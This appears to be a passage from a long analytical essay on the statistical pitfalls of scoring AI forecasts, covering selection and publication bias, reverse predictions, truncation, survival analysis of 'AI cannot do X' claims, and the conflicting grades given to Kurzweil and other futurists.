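Muehlhauser sorted the 65 remaining forecasts by who had made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Another 18 came from a close circle of futurists who had met in the 1990s on mailing lists about transhumanism and the technological singularity, or who corresponded regularly with people on those lists. And 23 came from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Those three groups supply 46 of the 65, or about 70%. (Muehlhauser puts the remainder at 29, but that would make 75 forecasts. It should be 19.)

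Muehlhauser thought the sample could be heavily biased because most of the forecasts had been easy for the searchers to find. MIRI, which had hired the searchers, had also created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. One of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to the circle of 1990s futurists. Muehlhauser suggested that searchers with other social connections, for instance in machine learning, might have found a fairly different set.

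This also weakens the comparison between experts and amateurs. If many people in both groups read the same mailing lists and answered the same interviewer, their predicted dates could be similar because they had been talking to each other. Kruel's interviewees, who included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, were more varied than the futurists, but they were answering Kruel's request for a forecast rather than volunteering one. More than a third of this dataset of public statements is therefore closer to a small survey.

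The dataset also has a long gap between 1971 and 1992. The search found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from those years, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. According to Muehlhauser, few experts at the time discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Senior researchers on a 1984 panel warned each other about inflated expectations, but such warnings don't predict a date. The dataset therefore has very little from the period when the field was most cautious. Most of the missing forecasts were probably never written, though some may exist in print.

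Muehlhauser found several qualifying forecasts that weren't in the collection, and he suspected that more reading would uncover many others. He also noted that much of the dataset relied on secondary sources, which he had often found to differ from the originals. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey of machine learning researchers, cites an AI Impacts count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018. That figure includes surveys as well as individual statements, so it isn't directly comparable to the 65, but it suggests that the cleaned dataset holds a small part of the total.

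### Why early dates are easier to find

Even a search that didn't favor particular websites would probably collect too many predictions with early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives five reasons, three of which concern what people choose to say.

People tend to state beliefs that they think others don't share. The phrase "homeopathy works" gets more search results than "homeopathy doesn't work", though this probably doesn't reflect what most people think. Authors likewise write books about AI because they have something surprising to say, which favors both very short and very long forecasts. The overall bias is toward short ones, because someone who expects human-level AI in ten years is more worried or excited than someone who expects it in a hundred, and has more reason to write about it. Publishers also prefer the more alarming book.

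The third is that people who answer questions about the future may feel they have nothing to contribute if their answer is "not by then". AI Impacts illustrates this with ten imaginary books about the year 2050, whose authors each expect AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, because it would be part of the world they are describing, and the others will leave it out. If the five who mention AI also give their decade, a compiler who reads all ten books will record five forecasts with a median in the 2020s. The true median of the ten authors is around 2050, so the compiler's median is about 25 years too early, even though each forecast was recorded correctly.

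The remaining two reasons are a recording error, which a careful compiler can avoid, and the tendency of optimists to become experts.

### Reverse predictions

The recording error concerns reverse predictions, statements that something will *not* have happened by a date. In 2002 Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a bet about the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each spend two hours chatting by text with a computer and with each of three people. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank as high for humanness as at least two of the people. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins.

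Kurzweil and Kapor made equally precise predictions with the same deadline, but the original dataset contained only Kurzweil's. The omission is odd because the statement they bet on, "By 2029 no computer – or “machine intelligence” – will have passed the Turing Test", was Kapor's position. Whoever entered Kurzweil's prediction had to reverse the statement to get a date for AI.

On a scorecard, entering a bet for both sides adds one correct prediction and one wrong one. Entering it for Kurzweil alone adds only a hit or only a miss, depending on the outcome. The effect is easier to see with a larger group. Suppose that an interviewer in 2000 asked 100 people whether human-level AI would exist by 2020, and that 30 said yes and 70 said no. The group's hit rate is 70%. A compiler who looks for "predictions of AI" and enters only the 30 gets a hit rate of zero, the same as someone who set out to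 list failures.

The same error distorts dates, as the "70 years" entries show. The original dataset contained several forecasts of AI in 70 years, all from a group who had apparently been choosing between AI within 70 years, much later, or never. The dataset included only the people who chose "within 70 years." If 90 of 100 people in one such group chose that option and only 10 of 100 did in another, both groups would have a median forecast of exactly 70 years. Whoever wrote the question chose the number, so a question about 40 years would have produced 40-year forecasts.

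Leaving out the people who said "much later" or "never" makes the group look more optimistic than it was. But these entries didn't necessarily pull the whole dataset toward early dates, because 70 years is more than twice the dataset's median wait of about 30. AI Impacts says it has tried to minimize the problem in its version. Its two-date coding helps because it can record Kapor's side, with 2029 as a latest unlikely year.

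### Do surveys give later dates than public statements?

If early dates are recorded disproportionately often, survey respondents should give later dates than similar people who volunteer predictions. Respondents usually agree to take part before they see the question. They answer anonymously, answering takes little effort, and they don't need to have anything surprising to say. Readers can also easily check whether a survey counted the people who answered "not by then".

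Armstrong and Sotala had tried such a comparison and found later dates in the survey data, but their only survey was Michie's poll of the early 1970s, while most of the public statements they used came from recent decades. AI Impacts objected that the circumstances were too different for the comparison to reveal much about the effect of surveys themselves. It matched seven sets of survey answers with statements by similar people. The table gives AI Impacts' figures, with a range for the comparison date where a survey mixed two kinds of people.

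| Survey | Who answered | Median date in comparable statements | Median date in survey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | 11 years later |
| Kruel | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | 2 years earlier |
| AGI-09 | People at a 2009 AGI conference | 2033 | 2040 | 7 years later |
| FHI | People at a 2011 AGI conference, concerned about AI's impact | 2033–2062 | 2050 | Within the range |
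| Klein | Readers of a blog | 2030–2062 | 2050 | Within the range |
| AI@50 | Conference-goers, polled informally | 2051–2062 | 2056 | Within the range |
| Bainbridge | 26 technology experts | 2062 | 2085 | 23 years later |

(AGI researchers are those who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, machines with broad human-like ability.)

In three of the seven rows, the survey date is later than those in the statements. In one row it is two years earlier, and in the other three it falls near the middle of the statements' range. Measured from the midpoint of each range, the average gap is about six years.

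AI Impacts gives different estimates of the gap on different pages. It writes "on the order of a decade" on the dataset page and "less than a decade" on the page on publication biases. On a third page, devoted to this comparison, it starts with "roughly a decade", then gives 0 to 2 decades, and concludes that public statements are probably less than a decade early. AI Impacts calls the comparison rough and non-rigorous, but quoting just one of these pages could easily make the estimate sound firmer than it is.

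The row with the largest gap has a bigger problem. AI Impacts uses 2062 as the median date for public statements by "other" people (neither AI researchers nor futurists). Its table of group medians gives 2101 for such people since 2000, and it doesn't explain the difference. With 2101, the Bainbridge survey would be 16 years earlier than the statements. The three ranges would also widen, and the average gap across all seven rows would change from six years later to seven or eight years earlier. The dataset has only six "other" people since 2000, so their median is unsurprisingly unstable and a poor basis for four rows of the comparison.

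The two Kruel rows have a different flaw, because AI Impacts included Kruel's interviews in both the surveys and the public statements. Those rows partly compare people with themselves, which would hide some of any real gap. Only the AGI-09 row, with a difference of seven years, is free of both problems. It is limited evidence, since it comes from one conference whose attendees weren't a neutral sample. A commenter on *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post that Armstrong published on Sotala's behalf, called people at AGI conferences "extremely self-selected".

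The argument that early dates get more publicity is therefore stronger than the estimate of how much more they get. AI Impacts also points out that people may publicly name a later year than the one they privately think most likely, because they happened to be discussing that year. Their statements would then be less optimistic than they are themselves, and the gap would look smaller than it really is.

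### Optimists who become experts

A survey of AI experts can't correct for who joins the field, even if every expert responds. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's forecast as a mixture of what they know about AI and other factors, such as general optimism. People who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and those who expect human-level machines soon are more likely to go into AGI research. The experts would then be more optimistic than equally well-informed people in other careers, and the dates they forecast would be too early.

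The group medians fit this account. Among statements made since 2000, the median earliest likely year was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2030 for futurists. The "other" group had the latest median, though it is unstable, as already described. AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 statements in these groups, so any bias they share has a large effect on the total. Surveys don't correct for this, because about 80% of those that AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at the same two groups.

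AI Impacts estimates the resulting bias at "roughly decades", much larger than its estimate for publication bias. It treats the gaps between groups as an upper limit on the bias, and argues that most of each gap comes from the smaller group's distance from the overall average. Suppose that one AI researcher in ten works on AGI, and that AGI researchers' predictions average 2033 while the rest average 2051. The overall average is then about 2049, which is 16 years later than the AGI researchers' average but only 2 years earlier than the others'.

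But the gaps could have other causes, such as wishful thinking or the common habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take. AGI researchers might also know more about how close AGI is, and AI Impacts concedes that it can't rule this out. That concession looks more important now than it did in 2015. The AGI researchers' median was 2033, and by early 2026 Metaculus forecasters had reached the same year after moving their date almost four decades earlier. If human-level AI does arrive around then, the group AI Impacts considered most biased will have predicted the date more accurately than the AI researchers who seemed more sober.

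Over-recording early dates therefore misrepresents what people *believed*. It also distorts the hit rate only if the early dates turn out to be wrong more often than the late ones.

### Claims that AI cannot do a task

These databases contain dates for human-level AI but nothing about individual tasks. A compiler grading claims such as "AI agents won't be able to prepare a company's accounts by 2027" therefore can't apply the seven-year or twenty-year correction from AI Impacts. Lessons from the mistakes made in collecting the predictions are easier to apply to such claims.

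A claim that AI won't be able to do something by a date is a reverse prediction, the kind that dropped out of the original dataset. A search for forecasts of what AI *will* do is likely to miss it. A search for "cannot" claims is also selective. If a moderator asks ten panelists whether agents will be able to prepare accounts by 2027, and eight say yes, a compiler of "cannot" claims will record only the other two. That works for a scorecard about "cannot" claims, but the hit rate can't show whether the doubters on the panel forecast better than the believers. The moderator also chose the deadline, like the 70 years in the original dataset, and the two doubters may have been just as confident that agents would still be unable to prepare accounts by 2035.

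People tend not to state the obvious, and this could matter even more for predictions about tasks than for predictions about dates. Hardly anybody writes an article to argue that AI agents can't run a hospital on their own. People are more likely to write that agents can't do a task after somebody has claimed that they can, which often happens when the task is nearly within reach. If so, published "cannot" claims will fail more often than people's beliefs about what AI can't do, and even a compiler who collects every published claim will underestimate how accurate those beliefs are. We can't test this with the databases, because they don't include claims that seemed too obvious to make. A survey could test it by asking people about every task on a fixed list that includes dull ones.

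Muehlhauser's point about social networks applies here almost unchanged. A search that starts from AI forums will mostly find the claims about what AI cannot do that people there like to argue about, while a search of accounting or nursing journals would find claims by people who know the tasks well and may never have heard of the forums. Asking only people who build agents has the same drawback that AI Impacts described for AI researchers, because people who build agents presumably chose that work partly because they expected agents to succeed.

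## Why do the predictions that can be graded today give a distorted score?

A compiler can't grade a prediction until its outcome is known, and some outcomes take much longer than others. In 2026 anyone can grade a forecast that human-level AI would arrive by 1995, but a forecast for 2045 is probably still open. A scorecard of resolved predictions therefore over-represents those that looked a short way ahead or were made long ago. Even a compiler who had found every prediction ever made would have this problem.

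Armstrong and Sotala faced this problem in their analysis of 95 published dates for human-level AI. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, most of them made before the "AI winter", a slump in the field's funding and reputation in the 1980s and 1990s. When they plotted how many years away each failed date had been when it was predicted, they saw an "uncanny similarity" to their graphs for experts and non-experts. They inferred that recent predictions may well suffer from the same biases and errors as the failed ones.

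AI Impacts thinks this inference is wrong, because the predictions that have already failed are disproportionately ones that were made early and looked only a short way ahead. A prediction made in 2000 could have failed by 2012 only if it looked less than 12 years ahead, while one made in 1960 could have looked 50 years ahead and still have failed. And since there was no human-level AI in 2012, every prediction of its arrival that had resolved by then had failed.

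### The objection in numbers

The table puts numbers on an imaginary history that AI Impacts uses to illustrate its point. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, ten people predict that some event will happen within 10 years, ten say within 20 years and ten say within 30. At the end of 2010 it still hasn't happened. Each cell stands for ten people.

| Year of prediction | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years |
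|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Failed in 1990 | Failed in 2000 | Failed in 2010 |
| 1990 | Failed in 2000 | Failed in 2010 | Open until 2020 |
| 2000 | Failed in 2010 | Open until 2020 | Open until 2030 |

The 90 predictions looked 20 years ahead on average. Of the 60 that failed, 30 looked 10 years ahead, 20 looked 20 years ahead and 10 looked 30 years ahead, so their average is

$$\frac{30\times 10+20\times 20+10\times 30}{60}\approx 16.7 \text{ years}$$

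The 30 open predictions have an average horizon of 26.7 years. People forecast in the same way in all three years, but the failed forecasts still have shorter horizons on average than the rest.

If forecasting habits never change, the failed predictions should look different from the whole set. For the two to match here, a new group of forecasters in 2010 would need, at a minimum, 60 people who say 10 years, 30 who say 20, and nobody who says 30. That group would be three times as large as any earlier one, and its forecasts would be much shorter. A close match would therefore suggest that recent forecasters differ from their predecessors, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded.

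The hit rate is distorted too. At the end of 2010, it is 0 out of 60. If the event happens in 2015, all 30 open predictions come true, and the hit rate for the same 90 people becomes 30 out of 90, or 33%.

The bias would be small if predictions looked only a short way ahead compared with the time between one prediction and the next. If the three groups in the example had made their forecasts a century apart, nearly all the forecasts would have resolved by the time anyone graded them. AI Impacts reports that in the real dataset, the typical forecast length and the typical gap between forecasts are both around twenty years.

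None of this shows that recent predictions are good. AI Impacts found similar waits in predictions made before and after 2000, and counts this against current methods if the earlier ones were unsuccessful. But someone who says "within twenty years" every year is wrong until twenty years before the event and right from then on, so the same wait can be a bad forecast in one decade and a good one in another. A graph of 15 predictions also provides little evidence. If a third of all predictions fall in some range, a random sample of 15 will usually have two to eight in it, so a resemblance could easily be luck.

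### Short cases and missing cases

Epidemiologists call this bias truncation. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* explains that if analysts keep only patients whose outcome they have observed, people infected recently get into the sample only if their stays were short. The average stay is therefore too low, and the error is worse while an outbreak is growing, because more of the cases are recent.

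The error can be large. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* estimates how long people in Wuhan took to develop COVID-19 symptoms, from 65 cases recorded by January 20, 2020. Correcting for truncation raised the average from 3.49 to 4.69 days. AI predictions probably have the same growth problem, since most of those in AI Impacts' dataset were recent when it analyzed them.

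Epidemiologists often can't control which cases are missing from their data. *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* gives the example of people infected with HIV through blood transfusions. Researchers could identify only those who had developed AIDS before the study ended, and had no list of people who were infected but still well.

Scorecard compilers are usually better off than the AIDS researchers, because they can find claims that are still open and know when each was made. Such a claim is censored, meaning that only part of its history is known, but if it has stood for three years, we know that nothing refuted it in that time. A compiler who deletes the open claims loses this information and ends up in the same position as the researchers.

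### Deadlines don't remove the problem

A claim with a deadline will eventually prove right or wrong, but one outcome can be known earlier than the other. For example, a successful demonstration in 2027 would refute the claim that AI agents won't be able to prepare a company's accounts before 2031, but nothing can confirm it until the end of 2030. If someone compiling a scorecard checks a hundred such claims in 2027, every one that has resolved will be wrong.

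Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found this flaw in tests of how well AI models forecast. To avoid waiting, researchers often give a model old questions whose answers are now known. One dataset kept questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a "yes" could have resolved that question so early, so a model that knew how the researchers had chosen the questions could answer it without knowing anything about Sudan. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way, and in another dataset at least 10% were trivial to answer for the same reason.

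Their remedy is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been checked by the grading date. For dated claims about AI, this means ignoring a claim until its deadline has passed, even if the claim has already failed.

Among milestones that aren't yet due, only the ones that come early get a grade, which makes experts look more pessimistic than they were. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* has this problem, though it is easy to miss. The article compares experts' dates for AI milestones with what happened, and sensibly lists milestones that are still to come separately. It counts six dates as too early and six as too late, and finds no consistent bias. But the experts had put two of the milestones in 2026, which was still in the future when the article was written. One, about an AI's choice of moves in a computer game, had already happened in 2022, so its date could count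 as too late. The other, working out the physics of a complex virtual world, hadn't happened, so it stayed open.

Graders can also score a prediction early if they judge that its outcome is no longer in doubt. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks did this in mid-2026 for seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028. He marked six "no earlier than" predictions as right and one "by 2026" prediction as too optimistic. For instance, he marked as right his prediction that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the biggest US cities before 2028, because he expected the robotaxi company Waymo to reach ten in 2026 and couldn't see it growing fivefold in 2027.

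Brooks graded every prediction dated before 2030, so he wasn't picking out the ones that had gone his way. But this means some of the grades are themselves forecasts, and he might have to reverse one.

### Claims that can only lose

Many capability claims have no deadline. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who said of a plane that held ten people, "There will never be a bigger plane built." One bigger plane was enough to refute this prediction, but if nobody had built one, the prediction could never have been proved right.

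Likewise, a demonstration can refute "AI will never do X," but nothing can confirm it. A demonstration can also confirm "AI will one day do X," which no number of failed attempts can refute.

Suppose a compiler collects 60 undated claims that AI agents cannot do some task, each about a different task, and agents have since done 15 of them. A score based on resolved claims alone is 0 out of 15. If 60 other people had each said that agents would one day do a different one of these tasks, their score would be 15 out of 15. The doubters would score 0% and the believers 100% if agents had done any number of the tasks from one to 60, because the scores depend entirely on how people worded their claims.

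The doubters' other 45 claims haven't been refuted, but they haven't come true either. What has happened so far fits "never" and "not for another six months" equally well. Counting these claims as correct would give the doubters a score of 75%, but that score depends on when people made the claims. If the compiler adds 40 claims published last month, none of them refuted yet, the score rises to 85%, even though nobody's forecasting has improved. If the compiler adds nothing and waits, the score can only stay the same or fall.

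For undated claims, a scorecard should report the counts: 15 refuted, 45 open, none confirmed. It should score dated claims separately. Only dated claims can be confirmed, so a combined hit rate would depend on their share of the sample. An author can make a "never" claim gradable by adding a distant date. Five of Brooks's 19 still-open predictions use "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

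### Grading every claim at the same age

The number of open claims is hard to interpret without their ages, because an old claim has had more chances to fail. Age also matters for AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that a benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the two most consistent predictors of saturation, the point at which top models score too well to be told apart.

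A compiler can allow for the claims' ages by applying the same test to each one, such as whether anyone refuted it within two years. Suppose people made the 60 "cannot" claims in three batches, and the compiler grades them at the end of 2026.

| Claims made at the start of | Number | Refuted in first year | Refuted in second year | Refuted in third year | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
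| 2025 | 20 | 2 | 3 | – | 15 |
| 2026 | 20 | 2 | – | – | 18 |
| Total | 60 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 45 |

After one year, 54 of the 60 claims (90%) were still standing. Only the 40 older claims can be scored at two years, and 30 of them (75%) were still standing then. Only the 20 claims from 2024 can be scored at three years, and 12 of them (60%) were still standing.

The three-year score has to leave out all claims less than three years old, including the seven that have already failed. If a compiler adds those seven because they are already settled, the score becomes 12 standing out of 27, or 44%. Including them is the same mistake as grading a dated claim before its deadline.

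### A survival curve for claims

Grading at a fixed age wastes data, since the three-year score ignores 40 of the 60 claims. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients followed for different lengths of time, can use all of them. "Survival" only means that the event being studied hasn't happened yet. *Survival probabilities (the Kaplan-Meier method)* (Bland and Altman, 1998) uses a study of 38 women with fertility problems, where the event was conceiving a child.

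The Kaplan-Meier method splits time into short steps. For each step, it calculates what share of the cases still under observation got through without the event. It then multiplies the shares together. In Bland and Altman's example, 32 of the 38 women had not conceived after one month, and 27 of those 32 had not conceived after two. The estimated chance of getting through both months without conceiving is $32/38 \times 27/32$, or 71%. Women count in the calculation only until the researchers stop following them.

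With $n_i$ claims under observation at the start of year $i$ and $d_i$ refuted during it, the estimated share surviving to the end of year $t$ is

$$S(t)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

For the 60 claims, the calculation runs as follows.

1. All 60 claims enter their first year and 6 fail, so the share that survives is $54/60=0.90$. The 18 open claims from 2026 now leave, because nobody has seen their second year.
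2. That leaves 36 claims entering their second year, of which 6 fail. The share that survives is $30/36=0.83$, and the running total is $0.90\times 0.83=0.75$. The 15 open claims from 2025 leave.
3. The remaining 15 claims enter their third year and 3 fail. The share that survives is $12/15=0.80$, which brings the total to $0.75\times 0.80=0.60$.

So an estimated 60% of such claims last three years. Scoring only resolved claims gave 0%, and counting open claims as correct gave 75%. The estimate matches the fixed-age score because all three batches in this example failed at the same rate at each age. It is slightly more precise, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 78%, compared with 39% to 81% for the 20 oldest claims. The interval is still wide because only 15 claims entered the third year.

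Timing also matters when comparing two groups of forecasters. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) describe a lung cancer trial in which 81% of patients relapsed after radiotherapy alone and 69% after radiotherapy with chemotherapy. They call these percentages potentially misleading because the figures ignore how long patients stayed well, which was a median of 232 days with radiotherapy alone and 402 days with both treatments. Similarly, a simple count would rate two skeptics equal if each had a quarter of their claims refuted, even if this took three months for one and three years for the other.

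*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) is a precedent for treating statements this way. It uses Wikipedia's list of conjectures and records how long 60 of them took to be proved or disproved and, for 84 open ones, the time since they were proposed.

### When open claims differ from the rest

The method assumes that censoring is unrelated to outcome, meaning that claims that leave the calculation have the same prospects as claims of the same age that stay in. In the example, claims leave only because the grading date arrived. The claims that leave early are always the newer ones, so the assumption fails if newer claims have different prospects.

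*Trial emulation and survival analysis for disease incidence registers* discusses a medical example of this. Kidney patients who received transplants more recently may have survived longer because treatment had improved. Earlier patients had been followed for longer and accounted for more of the deaths, so a survival curve that didn't account for the year of transplant would probably make survival look too poor.

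Newer claims about AI may last longer than older ones, because people stop saying that AI can't do something once it has done it, so the newer claims may concern harder tasks. But if progress is speeding up, newer claims may fail sooner. Suppose that 8 of the 20 claims from 2026 failed in their first year instead of 2. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of three-year survival drops from 60% to 53%, which is wrong for both old and new claims. Of the 2024 claims, 60% were still standing after three years. The 2026 claims are down to 60% after one year, and if they then fail at the same rate as the older claims, only 40% will last three. With enough claims, the compiler should draw a separate curve for each year's claims.

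Clark and colleagues also note that the method treats events as independent. One new model can refute a dozen claims in a week, so the usual interval is probably too narrow.

A more direct violation occurs when an author withdraws or narrows a claim because agents are getting close. If the compiler treats the claim as censored from that day, it leaves the sample just when it was most likely to fail, and the survival estimate comes out too high. As a rough check, *Survival Analysis Part IV* suggests rerunning the calculation with the suspicious cases counted as failures. If authors withdrew four of the 18 open claims from 2026 at the end of their first year, counting those four as refuted lowers the three-year estimate from 60% to 56%. If they withdrew all 18, it falls to 40%. As the article points out, the check works best when there are few such cases, which is also when the bias is small.

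Refutations can also be recorded late. Bland and Altman warn that when doctors find a recurring tumor only at a regular examination, the delay makes survival look longer than it was. Nobody checks claims about AI on a regular schedule. A claim that agents can't do a task may have been false for a year before anyone shows it, and if the task is dull enough, nobody may ever try. Until someone does, the claim stays among the 45 open ones although it is already false.

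## What counts as one prediction, and how much does the answer change a score?

A compiler who has sixty separate claims can count them. Predictions in a book are harder to count, because a sentence may contain several predictions or repeat an earlier one. The compiler has to choose what counts as one prediction (the unit of scoring), which could be a sentence, a distinct claim, a document or a person.

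Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) is a good test of how much this choice matters. The book describes life in 2009 and 2019 in long runs of connected, present-tense statements. Kurzweil has put his accuracy for 2009 at 94% and at 86%, while outside graders have given him scores between 7% and 42%.

### Six scores for Kurzweil

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that it was wrong to single out seven when he had made 108. By his count, 89 were entirely correct and 13 more were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. John Rennie's critical article in IEEE Spectrum, *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, puts the two groups together at 94.4% of the total.

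By October, Kurzweil had found 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he graded 115 of them correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, and claimed a score of 86% by counting the first two groups. He also accused his critics of selection bias, with some justification, since one of them had listed five "false" predictions and three accurate ones and left out nearly all the rest.

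Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier coded the dates of published AI forecasts, wasn't satisfied with any of the ratings of Kurzweil's predictions he found online. He graded ten of the predictions at random and found five more or less true and four more or less false. He then divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Eighteen people volunteered to grade them, and nine returned grades. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and was told to start at the top, so that anyone who gave up early would still have graded a random sample. The scale ran from 1 (true) through "weakly true", "cannot decide" and "weakly false" to 5 (false). Armstrong allowed Kurzweil two extra years, to 2011.

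In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong reports that 42% of the nine volunteers' 531 assessments were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. One volunteer graded all 172 statements and so supplied about a third of the assessments, but averaging the nine volunteers' results instead of pooling all their grades made very little difference. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, graded the same statements more harshly, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Its members could pick which statements to grade, and Armstrong hadn't told them to judge each one separately from its neighbors.

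In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Of the 34 people who sent in grades, 24 graded every statement. About 24% of the grades were "true" or "weakly true", and about two thirds were "false" or "weakly false". More than half of all grades were "false".

Dan Luu gave the lowest score. He graded Wikipedia's bulleted list of Kurzweil's predictions rather than the book itself, using the list as it stood when Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis cited it in support of the 86% figure. Luu found 4 right out of 59, or 7 out of 62 with some doubtful entries added.

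| Grader | Predictions | Years they concern | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 | 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | 59 | 1985 to 2019 | 7% |

(The first two rows count "essentially correct" as a hit, and the next three count "weakly true". Youtopia's list accidentally left out one statement.)

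### How much is splitting, and how much is grading?

Kurzweil's two counts give a rough idea of how much splitting alone can change a score. His score fell eight points when the count went from 108 predictions to 147, though some of that drop may be due to regrading. His way of dividing the text is hard to reduce to a rule. The first sentence about 2009, which calls portable computers both the main kind and much lighter than before, became two predictions, both correct. A later entry joins two full sentences into one prediction. Another combines the claim that personal computers come in many shapes and sizes, which Rennie points out nobody would have disputed, with the claim that they are commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry.

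Armstrong's list had 25 more entries than Kurzweil's longer one. If all 25 came from splitting Kurzweil's entries more finely, and every extra piece was false, Kurzweil would still have had 127 hits out of 172, or 74%. So finer splitting explains at most about 13 of the 44 points between his 86% and the volunteers' 42%, and grading must account for the other 31 or more. The real effect of grading is probably larger, since the two extra years gave some of the "essentially correct" predictions time to come true.

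The individual grades support this. Kurzweil marked "three-dimensional chips are commonly used" correct, while Rennie cites a market forecast that even by 2015 such chips would make up only about 6% of the semiconductor market outside memory. Kurzweil also rated as "essentially correct" his prediction of computers with high-resolution displays, ranging in size from rings and pins to thin books. Luu graded a similar prediction, of computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, as a miss because the word "and" required all four sizes and only book-sized computers had appeared.

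Luu's 7% also reflects a different choice of predictions. Of the 67 or so entries on the Wikipedia list, about 40 concern 2019 and only about 15 concern 2009. If Kurzweil's 2019 predictions had scored the 24% that Armstrong's volunteers gave for that year, and all the earlier ones the 42% they gave for 2009, the list would have scored about 31%. By this estimate, the choice of years accounts for 11 of the 35 points between 42% and 7%. The other 24 come from some mixture of stricter grading and Wikipedia's bullets, several of which count four or five sentences as a single prediction. Somebody would have to regrade the list to separate the two.

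Stricter grading could easily explain most of the difference. In the 2019 data, counting only "true" and not "weakly true" halves the score from 24% to 12%. Luu objects even to the 12%, which comes from adding up all the volunteers' grades. He calls it nonsensical because the volunteers had skipped questions. He prefers to average the grades for each statement, and then only 3 of the 105 statements round to "true".

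Luu's objection to adding up the grades seems overstated. Stopping partway through a randomly ordered list doesn't bias the total, and when Armstrong excluded the four volunteers who had left gaps, the percentages stayed the same to two significant figures. Averaging the grades for each statement also makes it hard for a statement to count as "true". If 29 of 34 volunteers grade a statement "true" and five grade it "false", the average is 1.59, which rounds to "weakly true". Fourteen statements, or 13%, had "true" as their most common grade, and six had it as their median. But Luu is right that a reader who sees "12% true" will probably think it is a share of predictions, when it is a share of grades.

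### Two reviews of futurists with opposite verdicts

Luu graded Kurzweil as part of a 2022 review of futurists, and found that every futurist in his independently chosen set had a poor record. Three months earlier, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had reached the opposite conclusion in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He judged that the writers he looked at were, as a group, mediocre at worst and certainly not clueless. Karnofsky was answering people who distrust all long-range forecasts about AI because they think past futurists did badly.

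The two reviews covered different people. Karnofsky wanted forecasters who weren't famous for having been right, so he searched for the "Big Three" of science fiction and took the names that came up: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to collect their predictions. Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and left out their fiction. It found predictions by reading and by searching for patterns in the text, and dropped any that were unrelated to technology. Where a prediction had no date, Arb usually filled in the author's average time horizon. Karnofsky then ignored the few predictions that looked less than 30 years ahead and excluded ambiguous cases and near misses from the hit rates.

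| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Hit rate if all of those count as misses | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% | 40% |

Luu left out six of the people on Wikipedia's list of futurists, including Stephen Hawking, mostly because they weren't notable or he couldn't easily find predictions to grade. Only three of the eight he covered had made enough concrete, dated predictions for a firm percentage: Kurzweil with 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku with 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon with 10%. Kaku's score comes from roughly the first half of his 1997 book *Visions*, which Luu read from the beginning, to avoid picking out the worst parts, but didn't finish.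 Luu discarded anything that a futurist said "may" happen, because such a statement can't be false, and he counted near misses as misses. He also added a few people from memory to have some successes for comparison, and warned that this could introduce bias. One of them was the programmer Steve Yegge, who got 4.5 out of 9.

Kurzweil is the only forecaster in both reviews. Karnofsky relied on grades from Armstrong's volunteers instead of grading him himself, and called Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". So most of the disagreement can't come from grading the same claims differently. Luu concedes that the three novelists do significantly better than the futurists he reviewed, even if near misses count against the novelists.

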